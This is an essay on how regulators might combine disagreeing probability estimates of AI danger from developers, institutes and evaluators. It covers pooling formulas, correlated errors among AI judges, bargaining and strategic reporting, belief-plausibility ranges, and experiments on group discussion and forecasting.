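Disagreement alone doesn't make a pool more accurate. If the evaluator said 70% instead of 40% and the model turned out not to be dangerous, the variance would rise, but the average squared error would rise by more, and the pool's error would more than double. A group gains from members who are reasonably accurate and make different mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found an example among AI forecasters. They tried every way of allotting five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model,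 on 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out of the best team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 because their forecasts were so similar. The differences are small and come from one tournament, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the general benefit of combining accurate forecasters who make different mistakes.

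### How shared errors limit the gain

Averaging removes less random error when estimators tend to make the same mistakes. To work out how much less, let σ² be the variance of each person's error and ρ the average correlation between two people's errors. Then

variance of the average's error = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

As the number of evaluators *n* grows, the variance of their average error falls towards ρσ² and no further, where σ² is the variance of each evaluator's error and ρ is the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. If each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the errors are independent, averaging three estimates reduces the standard deviation to 5.8 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three estimates reduces it to 8.2 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 7.1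 points.

The same formula tells us how many independent estimators a group is worth:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) describes how a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones. The effective number of independent sources cannot exceed 1/ρ, so when the correlation ρ is 0.5, a thousand evaluators provide less information than two independent ones.

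Recent research on AI models has found correlations high enough for this limit to matter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had panels of models choose the better of two responses, including one panel made up of a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of AI systems that forecast real events.

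| Source | Average correlation | Models | Effective number | Most that any number of models could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

(*The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 1.3 for its three models, but by the formula that is the ceiling.)

When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same ability. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. A more varied panel can help more. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok still had slightly more accurate majority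 votes than the mixed panel, 93.3% against 91.5%, because its members were much better individually.

These correlations are between AI models, and correlations between human evaluators may be lower or higher. But organisations that share a method also share its errors, so a regulator who wants a fourth estimate may learn more from an organisation with a different method than from one with the same method and a slightly better record.

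### When exchanging evidence beats averaging

Suppose three evaluators each give a model a 5% chance of being dangerous, then each runs a test and raises that estimate to 20%. The linear pool, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give a combined estimate of 20%. Whether that is right depends on whether the evaluators saw the same evidence.

Start with one evaluator. Her odds rose from 5/95, or 1 to 19, to 20/80, or 1 to 4. Her evidence therefore multiplied the odds by 19/4, or 4.75, which means that her test result was 4.75 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not. If the three tests are independent, in the sense that their errors are unrelated, someone who knows all three results should multiply the starting odds by 4.75 three times:

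(1/19) × 4.75 × 4.75 × 4.75 = 5.64

Odds of 5.64 correspond to a probability of 85%. Each evaluator has one-third of the evidence, and no average of their estimates can reach 85%, because an average can't be higher than the highest estimate.

Tammet and colleagues give the rule for two people in this situation. Extended to *n* people with the same starting odds, it is:

combined odds = (odds₁ × … × oddsₙ) / (starting odds)^(n − 1)

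The division is necessary because each person's odds already include the starting odds, and simply multiplying them would count the starting odds *n* times.

In the opposite case, all three evaluators read the same test report. They have only one piece of evidence between them, and the correct answer is 20%. Someone who multiplied their evidence together would count the report three times and wrongly reach 85%. There are cases in between as well:

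| What the three evaluators saw | Correct combined estimate |
|---|---|
| The same test | 20% |
| Two saw the same test, one a separate test | 54% |
| Three separate tests | 85% |

All three evaluators report 20% in every row, so no formula that uses only these figures can be right in all three rows. The evaluators also have to say where their figures came from. Averaging separate evidence and multiplying shared evidence each add about 0.42 to the expected Brier score, which is more than the 0.25 that someone would score by always saying 50%.

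In the running example, if the developer, the institute and the evaluator all started from 5% and then saw separate evidence, the same calculation combines their estimates of 2%, 10% and 40% into 35%. The developer's evidence pointed to a lower risk, but the evaluator's pointed to a higher one and was much stronger. The regulator would restrict the model at 35%, but would release it at the 3.7% given by the extremised formula.

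Two evaluators' evidence about an AI model is rarely all shared or all separate. They may run different tests but use the same agent software, so a fault in the software affects both sets of results. The evaluators could handle this by listing the tests and assumptions behind their figures and counting each item once. They don't need to agree on a final number to do this, and it also works if they publish their reasons and let readers do the counting.

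### Aumann's agreement theorem

According to a famous argument, rational people who talk for long enough must end up with the same estimate. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior (the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence) and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

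The proof uses the set of situations compatible with what the two people commonly know. Because the first person's estimate is common knowledge, it has the same value, q₁, in all of these situations. Its average over them is therefore also q₁, and that average is the probability of the event given the common knowledge. By the same reasoning, the second person's estimate, q₂, equals this probability. The two people share a prior, so the probability is the same for both, and q₁ = q₂.

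Aumann illustrated the result with a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it once, and one gets heads and the other tails. If they began by considering every bias equally likely, the first now gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads and the second gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, agreement takes longer, because 2/3 could come from one head or from three heads and a tail. But Aumann's theorem implies that they will keep announcing and revising their estimates until they agree.

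Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two such people need to exchange only on the order of 1/ε² bits to bring their estimates within ε of each other with high probability, however much they know. Halving the remaining gap takes at most about four times as much communication. Lack of time is therefore a poor explanation for why real experts keep disagreeing.

Real negotiators don't meet the theorem's other conditions. They must start from the same prior, but people who have spent years at an AI company and people who have spent years studying its failures may have had different expectations before the first test. Each must report honestly and trust the other to do the same, but a developer with a product to release has a reason to shade its figure, and the evaluator knows this. They must also calculate correctly and know what kinds of evidence the other could have seen, which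 is difficult when confidentiality agreements cover much of it. Aumann pointed out that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

Aaronson describes a consequence of the theorem's assumptions that shows how far real people are from meeting them. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. If both are ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to average 90%. It may be higher or lower, but she can't predict which. So an evaluator who tells a developer "40%" and confidently expects to hear "5%" in reply is not in the situation Aumann described. If the two later agree on 15%, the theorem is no reason to think they did so by sharing evidence.

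Even ideal reasoners can agree on a poor estimate. Suppose a developer has two versions of a model, one dangerous and one safe. Only the evaluator knows which is dangerous, and only the developer knows which it will release. Each puts the chance of a dangerous release at 50%, so they agree, and neither learns anything from the other's estimate. If they shared what they know instead, both would be certain whether the release is dangerous. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use an abstract version of this example and show that agreement ensures accuracy if the parties' evidence is substitutable, which roughly means that each piece of evidence is less useful to someone who already has the other. In the example above, by contrast, each piece is useless without the other.

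### Bargaining as an average weighted by power

If negotiators don't share their evidence, they may simply split the difference, and the stronger party gets more of it. We can model this as

negotiated estimate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

where the weights *w* add up to 1 and represent bargaining power. Political economists often model compromise between parties in this way, as Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, note. If the developer has 60% of the power and the other two have 20% each, estimates of 2%, 10% and 40% produce

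(0.6 × 2%) + (0.2 × 10%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 11.2%

The negotiated estimate is below the regulator's threshold, whereas the equal average of 17.3% was above it. The developer knows the most about its model, and its estimates would deserve the most weight if they were also the most accurate. But bargaining power comes from control over access, money or publication, and need not match accuracy. Each party's bias also affects the result in proportion to its bargaining power. If the developer's estimates are on average 9 points too low and the others are unbiased, the equal average is 3 points too low and the negotiated estimate is 5.4 points too low.

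A veto produces bias even when nobody is biased. Suppose the true figure is always 20%, and the three parties always estimate 10%, 20% and 30%, with chance deciding who gets which. Their average is always correct. Now let the developer block any figure above its own estimate, so that the published figure is

the lower of (average, developer's estimate)

When the developer's estimate is 10%, the published figure is 10%. When it is 20% or 30%, the published figure is 20%. Over many reports, the published figures average 16.7%, which is 3.3 points too low, because the developer's low errors reduce the published figure but its high errors don't raise it. If the developer were willing to accept a figure up to 5 points above its own estimate, the bias would shrink to 1.7 points. An institute that could block any figure below its own would create the opposite bias.

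The effect can be larger if a veto prevents publication altogether. Suppose the true value is 20%, and a panel's average comes out at 10%, 20% or 30% equally often. If the developer blocks every report above 25%, readers see only the 10% and 20% reports, which average 15%. They can't correct for this unless they know how many reports the developer blocked.

### Incentives to exaggerate

Pooling by formula removes the bargaining, but the parties can still try to influence the result through the figures they submit. Suppose each party wants the published figure to be as close as possible to its own estimate. Under the linear pool, the evaluator notices that the honest average is 17.3%, well below its 40%. To bring the average of three reports up to 40%, it would have to report

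(3 × 40%) − 2% − 10% = 108%

so it reports 100%. The others respond by reporting 0%. They would like to go lower but can't. The average becomes

(0% + 0% + 100%) / 3 = 33.3%

Renault and Trannoy prove that a game of this kind has only one equilibrium outcome, a result that no party can improve for itself by changing its report. Here that outcome is nearly twice the honest average. The evaluator can report up to 60 points above its true estimate, but the developer can go only 2 points below its own, so their exaggerations don't cancel out. For dangers that most people consider unlikely, this favours whoever wants a high figure. Renault and Trannoy also cite a 2010 experiment by Marchese and Montefiori in which people exaggerated less than the theory predicts, so the real distortion may be smaller. The geometric mean of odds has a different weakness, which is that a single report of 0% makes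 the result 0% unless the organiser sets a minimum.

With the median, nobody can gain by exaggerating. When everyone reports honestly, the median is 10%. If the evaluator raises its report from 40% to 100%, the median stays at 10%, and if it reports less than 10%, the median falls further below the 40% it wants. The developer wants a lower median, but lowering its report changes nothing and reporting more than 10% raises the median. The institute already has the result it prefers.

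Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved a much more general result about rules in which each person names a preferred point on a line and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. He showed that if such a rule treats people alike, never rewards a false report, and never picks an outcome when everyone would prefer another, it must take the median of people's ballots, possibly with some fixed ballots added. There must be fewer fixed ballots than people. Later researchers, including Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call the fixed ballots phantom voters.

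A regulator could use the fixed ballots to build in caution. When three parties submit estimates, it may add one or two fixed ballots. Adding two at 100% makes the median equal to the highest of the three real estimates. For example, if the parties submit 2%, 10% and 40%, the median of all five ballots is 40%. Adding two at 0% instead produces the lowest estimate. Both rules are as safe from exaggeration as the plain median, so the regulator can choose between them according to whether it is more worried about underestimating or overestimating the danger.

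Moulin's result ensures only that parties report the figure they want published, which may not be the figure they believe. A developer that privately believes 15% but would like the public to read 2% will report 2% under the median. Scoring reports against later outcomes gives parties a reason to report what they believe, but as the first section explained, those outcomes may never come. The median also gives no protection if most of the parties have the same interest. If a developer and an evaluator that depends on it both report low figures, the median of three reports will be low whatever the third party reports.

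### Ranges, belief and plausibility

The regulator could keep the whole range, from 2% to 40%, instead of choosing a formula. The 15% threshold lies inside that range, so the decision depends on who is right, and another test might be worth its cost. The regulator couldn't see this from a single figure of 10.3% or 17.3%.

Ranges are also useful when the parties have estimated different things. Suppose one report puts the chance that a model enables a catastrophic cyberattack at 10%, and another puts the chance that it enables a biological attack at 40%. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is 46%. If the model could enable the cyberattack only in situations where it could also enable the biological one, the chance is 40%. If the two can never occur together, it is 50%. Someone who doesn't know how the dangers are related can still say that the chance is between 40%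 and 50%.

Lohn (2026) proposes a more elaborate method in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He starts with a six-sided die. We have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. We can be sure of only one star, so our belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides might all have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If asked for a probability, we might say 1/3, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star.

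Applied to AI, the method splits an expert's opinion into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Then

belief = C
plausibility = C + I = 1 − N
probability = C / (C + N)

Very different opinions can produce the same probability. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance gives a probability of 25%. So does an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, who knows almost nothing. More tests could change the second expert's estimate completely but would affect the first's much less.

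Lohn also shows that a large disagreement about probability may hide an agreement. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 25%, and a group of sceptics gave it 0.1%. Both could hold exactly the same belief in catastrophe:

| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
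| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

On these numbers, the groups agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is but disagree on the case against it. Nobody asked the participants for these three parts, so the table shows only what is possible. Judging from the arguments the two groups gave, Lohn thinks their beliefs in fact differed.

Combining such opinions brings back the choice between formulas. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, and the experts have independent evidence, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%, because neither has any evidence against a catastrophe. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. To measure the conflict, Lohn multiplies each expert's certainty in catastrophe by the other's certainty against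 it and adds the results:

(0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29

Yager's rule counts this conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, which gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Tammet and colleagues note that critics have objected to discarding conflict this way, and for a regulator the conflict may be the most important thing to know.

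The 4.2% also depends on an unstated assumption about the probability the experts started from. When neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as multiplying their odds, which is correct only if both started from 50%. If they had started from 5%, their reports of 15% and 20% would both be evidence of danger, and the correct combination would be 46%.

For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends a version of the geometric mean. In his example, two experts each assign 70% to ignorance, and their beliefs in catastrophe are 4.5% and 6%. The geometric method gives a combined belief of 5.2%, between the two. Dempster's rule, which treats their evidence as independent, gives 7.8%, higher than either. The same distinction separates the evaluators who read one test report from those who ran separate tests.

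Belief and plausibility also have drawbacks. Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can produce strange and widely varying results, and that experts may estimate belief and plausibility less accurately than probabilities, which they have practised more. A range may also be too wide to help anyone decide. An expert who claims total ignorance gives a belief of 0% and a plausibility of 100%, which no outcome can contradict, so a party that wants to avoid blame has a reason to overstate its ignorance. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the danger and against it. They could then score the probabilities against any outcomes that arrive, and use the other two answers to decide where more testing would be worthwhile.

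## Controlled experiments on discussion and averaging

The formulas in the previous section take each party's estimate as given. In practice, people often see each other's estimates, or talk, before they decide on their own estimates. Researchers have run experiments for decades on whether this makes a group more accurate, mostly using questions with known answers.

### When people see each other's answers

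In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and answered each question five times. After each round, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's answers on another two, and no information about the others' answers on the remaining two. They earned money for any answer within 40% of the truth and more for closer ones, so nobody gained by conforming.

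Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's combined estimate hardly improved. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. An observer counting outwards from the middle answers had to include about one more person on each side to reach it.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true chance that a model can complete some attack is 40%, and three evaluators see each other's estimates and revise them:

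| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 10%, 20%, 60% | 25%, 30%, 35% |
| Average | 30% | 30% |
| Average squared error of the three (in squared points) | 567 | 117 |
| Squared error of the average | 100 | 100 |
| Does the range contain the truth? | Yes | No |

Each evaluator has become much more accurate, which helps a reader who consults only one of them. But the average of their estimates is no more accurate than before, and a reader who relies on it can no longer tell from a wide spread that she should be careful.

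The psychologist Simon Farrell made the first of these points about the Zurich data, in which individual errors had fallen. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) agreed in *Reply to Farrell* but warned of "collective tunnel vision". They worried that an outside decision-maker would see several confident experts and assume that the truth lies somewhere between them.

The Zurich experiment had only 24 group results for each type of feedback, so it is better evidence that contact narrows the range of opinion than that contact never improves the average.

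The students all revised at the same time. When people speak in turn, they may start herding, which means following earlier speakers instead of using their own evidence. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each evaluator runs a separate test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The evaluators publish their verdicts one after another, and the first two both say "safe". A third evaluator whose own test indicates danger would calculate the odds that the model is safe as

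(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 2.33

She should therefore say "safe" too. Since she would have said so whatever her test showed, her verdict tells the fourth evaluator nothing, and everyone after her is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third evaluator effectively starts again. In a long line of evaluators, the chance that they end up following each other to the wrong answer is

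0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 15.5%

Adding more evaluators who publish in sequence doesn't reduce this error rate, but if 11 evaluators published simultaneously, their majority would be wrong only 7.8% of the time. Publishing probabilities instead of verdicts would also solve the problem in this example, because each evaluator could work out what every earlier test had shown. Frey and van de Rijt found in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* that influence harms crowds whose members decide in sequence.

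### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion should be most useful when each person knows something the others don't. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested this with 228 American students, who read about three fictional candidates for student president and then chose one in groups of four. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The rest of each profile was neutral.

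In some groups, every member read everything. In others, the researchers gave each member all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each person, so the group together still had all eight good points. This arrangement is now called a hidden profile, because the best option can be identified only by combining the members' facts.

| What members read | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
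|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% |
| Partial facts, mostly favouring B | 25% | 24% |
| Partial facts, some favouring B and some C | 21% | 12% |

Overall, 18% of the groups with partial facts found the best candidate, and in each group that did, at least two members had preferred him from the start. Initial disagreement didn't help either, although the researchers had expected it to make members exchange more facts.

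Stasser and Titus explain the failure partly by simple chance. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact that he or she knows. A fact known to only one member comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. After the discussion, members with partial facts remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had all read beforehand.

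A vote without any discussion would also have failed, since only about a quarter of the members preferred A beforehand, so the result is weaker evidence against meetings than it is often taken to be. No formula for combining votes can recover facts that the votes don't reflect. The experiment shows that discussion is an unreliable way to bring such facts together, and an organiser might do better by asking every member for a written list of evidence before anyone states a preference.

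The students had to hand back their papers before the discussion and rely on memory, whereas AI evaluators can bring their test reports. The students also had no way to prove which candidate was best. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook less information when they believe the task has a demonstrably correct answer. But an AI company may withhold a fact because it is confidential, and neither better memory nor more discussion would reveal it.

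### Who influences the group

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published an experiment in 2017 with more encouraging results than the one in Zurich. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes how they recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things like the number of candies in a jar. Most of them joined networks of 40, where they gave an estimate, saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to, and revised twice. In half the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest. The other 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

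| Type of group | Change in the error of the group's average |
|---|---|
| Equal connections | 10% lower |
| Central person's first estimate pulled towards the truth | 43% lower |
| Central person's first estimate pulled away from it | 19% higher |
| No contact | No significant change |

In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, about as much as in the centralised ones, but the average still became more accurate. People whose first estimates were accurate tended to revise them less, so they had more influence on the group's final estimates. Becker also ran simulations based on the Zurich data and concluded that the earlier experiment had been too small to detect such an improvement.

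We can see why stubbornness matters with a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, which Becker used to predict these results. In each round, each person keeps a share α of their own estimate and takes the rest from the average of the others. If everyone sees everyone else and the rounds continue indefinitely, the group converges on a weighted average of the first estimates, in which each person's weight is proportional to

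1 / (1 − α)

Take the three evaluators who started at 10%, 20% and 60% when the truth was 40%. If all three are equally stubborn, they converge on 30%. Now suppose one keeps 80% of her own estimate each round and the others keep 50%. Their weights are in the ratio 5 to 2 to 2. If the stubborn one started at 60%, the group converges on

(2 × 10% + 2 × 20% + 5 × 60%) / 9 = 40%

which is exactly right. If the stubborn one started at 10%, the group converges on 23.3%, which is worse than the plain average. Contact therefore helps when the people who hold out do so because they know more. An organisation may also hold out because it has a product to sell or a reputation to defend.

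In an open conversation, people can gain influence just by talking more. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, compared three minutes of online chat with repeated exchanges of numbers alone. They preregistered their hypotheses and divided 4,000 people into groups of 20. The average became more accurate in 54% of the groups that chatted and 45% of those that exchanged numbers, but neither result differed clearly from chance.

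Chat improved the group's average in 69% of groups when most members' first estimates were on the same side of the initial average as the truth, but in only 40% when most were on the opposite side. There was almost no link between how much people talked and how accurate they were. The most talkative person was therefore much like a random member with extra influence, and was more likely to pull the group toward the truth when most members were already on that side.

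This could be a problem for warnings about rare dangers. Suppose five experts put the chance of some harm at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 40%. The average is 10%, and four of the five are below it. If the truth is 3%, a randomly chosen dominant speaker has an 80% chance of moving the group's estimate towards the truth. If the truth is 30%, that chance is only 20%, and discussion will probably lead the group to discount a correct warning. The group can't tell which case it is in without knowing the true risk.

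When participants exchanged only numbers, the results depended little on whether the majority was right. The experiment didn't clearly show that exchanging only numbers was better than chat when the majority was wrong. Chat seemed better when the majority was right, but the evidence for that was also borderline.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four earlier experiments with 2,885 people. They found that concentrated influence tended to help when a few first estimates were far too high, and to hurt when the estimates were spread more evenly. A few very high estimates can greatly raise a plain average, but an influential person chosen at random probably didn't make one of them.

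A better averaging formula can sometimes fix the same problem without any discussion. The population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre, and the Zurich students' first estimates had an arithmetic mean of 2,644 but a geometric mean of 132. So when discussion beats a plain average of very uneven guesses, part of its advantage may come from the plain average being a poor choice. Organisers should compare discussion with the best formula available, which for probabilities may be the median or the geometric mean of odds.

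### Several small groups instead of one

Some of the best evidence for face-to-face discussion comes from 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked them eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, they answered all eight again individually.

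The researchers compared the methods using the 280 groups with complete data. The average of just four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. A second try didn't explain this, because averages of the revised answers improved by less than 3% on the questions nobody had discussed. The groups' answers were also more accurate than seven simple rules would have produced, including taking the median or following the most confident member, so the groups weren't just applying one of those rules. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 100 students in a laboratory, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

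The result gives only limited support to a single negotiated estimate, because one group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five people's first estimates. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of at least three groups. Discussion had made estimates more alike within each group but pushed different groups' estimates further apart, so the groups probably made different errors, which averaging could cancel out.

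After the discussion, the average of people's private answers was even more accurate overall than the groups' agreed answers, although this varied by question. Taking each private answer from a different group reduced the error by a further 26%. Five answers chosen this way were enough to beat the average of everyone's first estimates. Navajas and colleagues' results support letting people talk and then averaging what they privately believe, rather than asking them to agree on a figure.

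Regulators can't easily copy this design. They could convene separate panels of outside experts, but only a few organisations have direct access to an unreleased model. If every panel relied on the same developer's briefing, the panels' errors might not cancel out. Facts about landmarks are also easier to reason about in a minute than the intentions of future attackers. And nobody in the auditorium had a reason to argue for a wrong answer.

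### Meetings, Delphi and markets

The Delphi method is a compromise between isolation and open discussion. People give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with reasons, and then revise. An organiser usually averages the final round. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed experiments that compared it with other methods:

| Compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
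|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging separate estimates | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

Leaving out ties, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time if Delphi were no better than averaging. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time, so the evidence against ordinary discussion is much weaker. Counting studies doesn't measure the size of the advantage, and the count can mislead if researchers published their successes more often than their failures. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

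*Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2011) tested the four methods in one experiment. In a nominal group, people write down their own estimates, discuss them, and then estimate privately again. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose final value depends on the answer, so the price serves as the group's estimate. The researchers assigned 227 people to 44 small groups, 11 for each method, and asked them ten factual questions whose answers were percentages.

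The methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi matched ordinary meetings on eight questions and beat them on two. With only 11 groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. Group members also didn't hold different pieces of information, so the experiment didn't test which method would uncover a hidden profile. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports that markets and Delphi also performed equally well on long-term forecasts in a field experiment.

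Participants had clearer preferences than the accuracy results would justify. They rated talking in person above communicating by computer and found meetings cooperative and effective. They liked prediction markets least and found them the most difficult. Officials who choose a procedure because participants liked it may therefore choose meetings whether or not meetings produce more accurate estimates.

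Anonymity doesn't protect a group from a mistake that most of its members find convincing. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of Delphi and found that people influenced each other substantially, even though they were anonymous and exchanged little information. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on whether a question was "tricky", meaning that people were likely to answer it confidently but wrongly. A failed capability test could raise such a question. If a model fails because the testers gave it poor tools, several experts may confidently conclude that it lacks the skill, and another round of Delphi could make them more certain.

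### The Good Judgment Project

The largest experiments on forecasting real events came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It took part in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events, and the organisers scored the estimates once the outcomes were known.

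*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) describes how the project randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to online teams. Team members could share information and criticise each other's reasoning, but each still gave a separate forecast. They were more accurate than people working alone, by 23% according to Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015). Because the assignment was random, the advantage can't simply be due to better forecasters choosing to join teams. Extra motivation could still have contributed to it, along with shared information.

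The project later compared polls with prediction markets. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one or the other and collected forecasts on 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But team polls beat the markets when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for calibration, including by extremising it.

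As in Buenos Aires, what worked was discussion followed by separate estimates, which were then combined by a formula. The formula took its weights from track records, which the project could build up because its questions usually had answers within months. An organiser who asks whether an AI system could help cause a catastrophe has no comparable record to use.

### Readers who hear both sides

None of these experiments tested a report that leaves the disagreement unresolved. Research on debate between AI systems comes closer because it measures how reading opposing arguments affects people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar area of science or technology, read a debate in which two copies of Anthropic's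 Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, and then chose again.

Reading the debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. In another experiment, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, whether or not that answer was right. Their accuracy did not change significantly (51% before, 49% after). These results offer some support for publishing both sides of a dispute, though more than four in ten people still chose wrongly after reading the debate. They also had only two answers to choose from, one of which was true, whereas both parties to a dispute over an AI system may be wrong.

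A weighted vote was the most accurate group procedure for human judges. Its accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. People judging alone gained 16 points, so reading the debate may account for most of the vote's 19-point gain. None of the group procedures significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even when the researchers added more judges.

Carro and colleagues also found that discussion could suppress a correct minority. In panels of similar judges, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs. This happened even when the correct minority had been more confident before the discussion. The pattern reversed in panels with more varied members. Reporting each judge's first answer alongside the panel's final view would let readers see these changes of mind.

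### What changes when organisations have a stake

The experiments' findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Exchanging views tends to help when people first form their own estimates, when those who know more have more influence, and when members share evidence that the others lack. Disputes over dangerous AI capabilities often don't fully meet any of these conditions.

Developers, evaluators and government institutes may read each other's reports before they publish, which makes their first estimates less independent. An organiser can partly correct this by collecting private figures before any meeting, but participants' influence on one another is harder to correct. The Zurich researchers deliberately left out competition, group pressure and authority, and paid the students only for accuracy. As the previous section described, real negotiators have bargaining power and incentives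 to shade their figures. An evaluator may also want to protect its record of warnings or its future access.

Attaching names to opinions can also change what people are willing to say. Becker cites a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed much less when they were anonymous than when they could see each other. Representatives of organisations aren't anonymous, and their employers may expect them to defend a position. They might conform less than students do because they have instructions, or more because they need to keep working together. We can't tell which effect is stronger from experiments on strangers.

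The geopolitical tournament is closer to estimating AI capabilities than trivia is, because the forecasters faced real uncertainty and had to decide which evidence mattered. But they were volunteers competing to be accurate, and they had no power over the events or the publication of the results. The tournament's findings probably apply best to outside forecasters who advise a regulator, and less well to organisations whose models or reputations are at stake.

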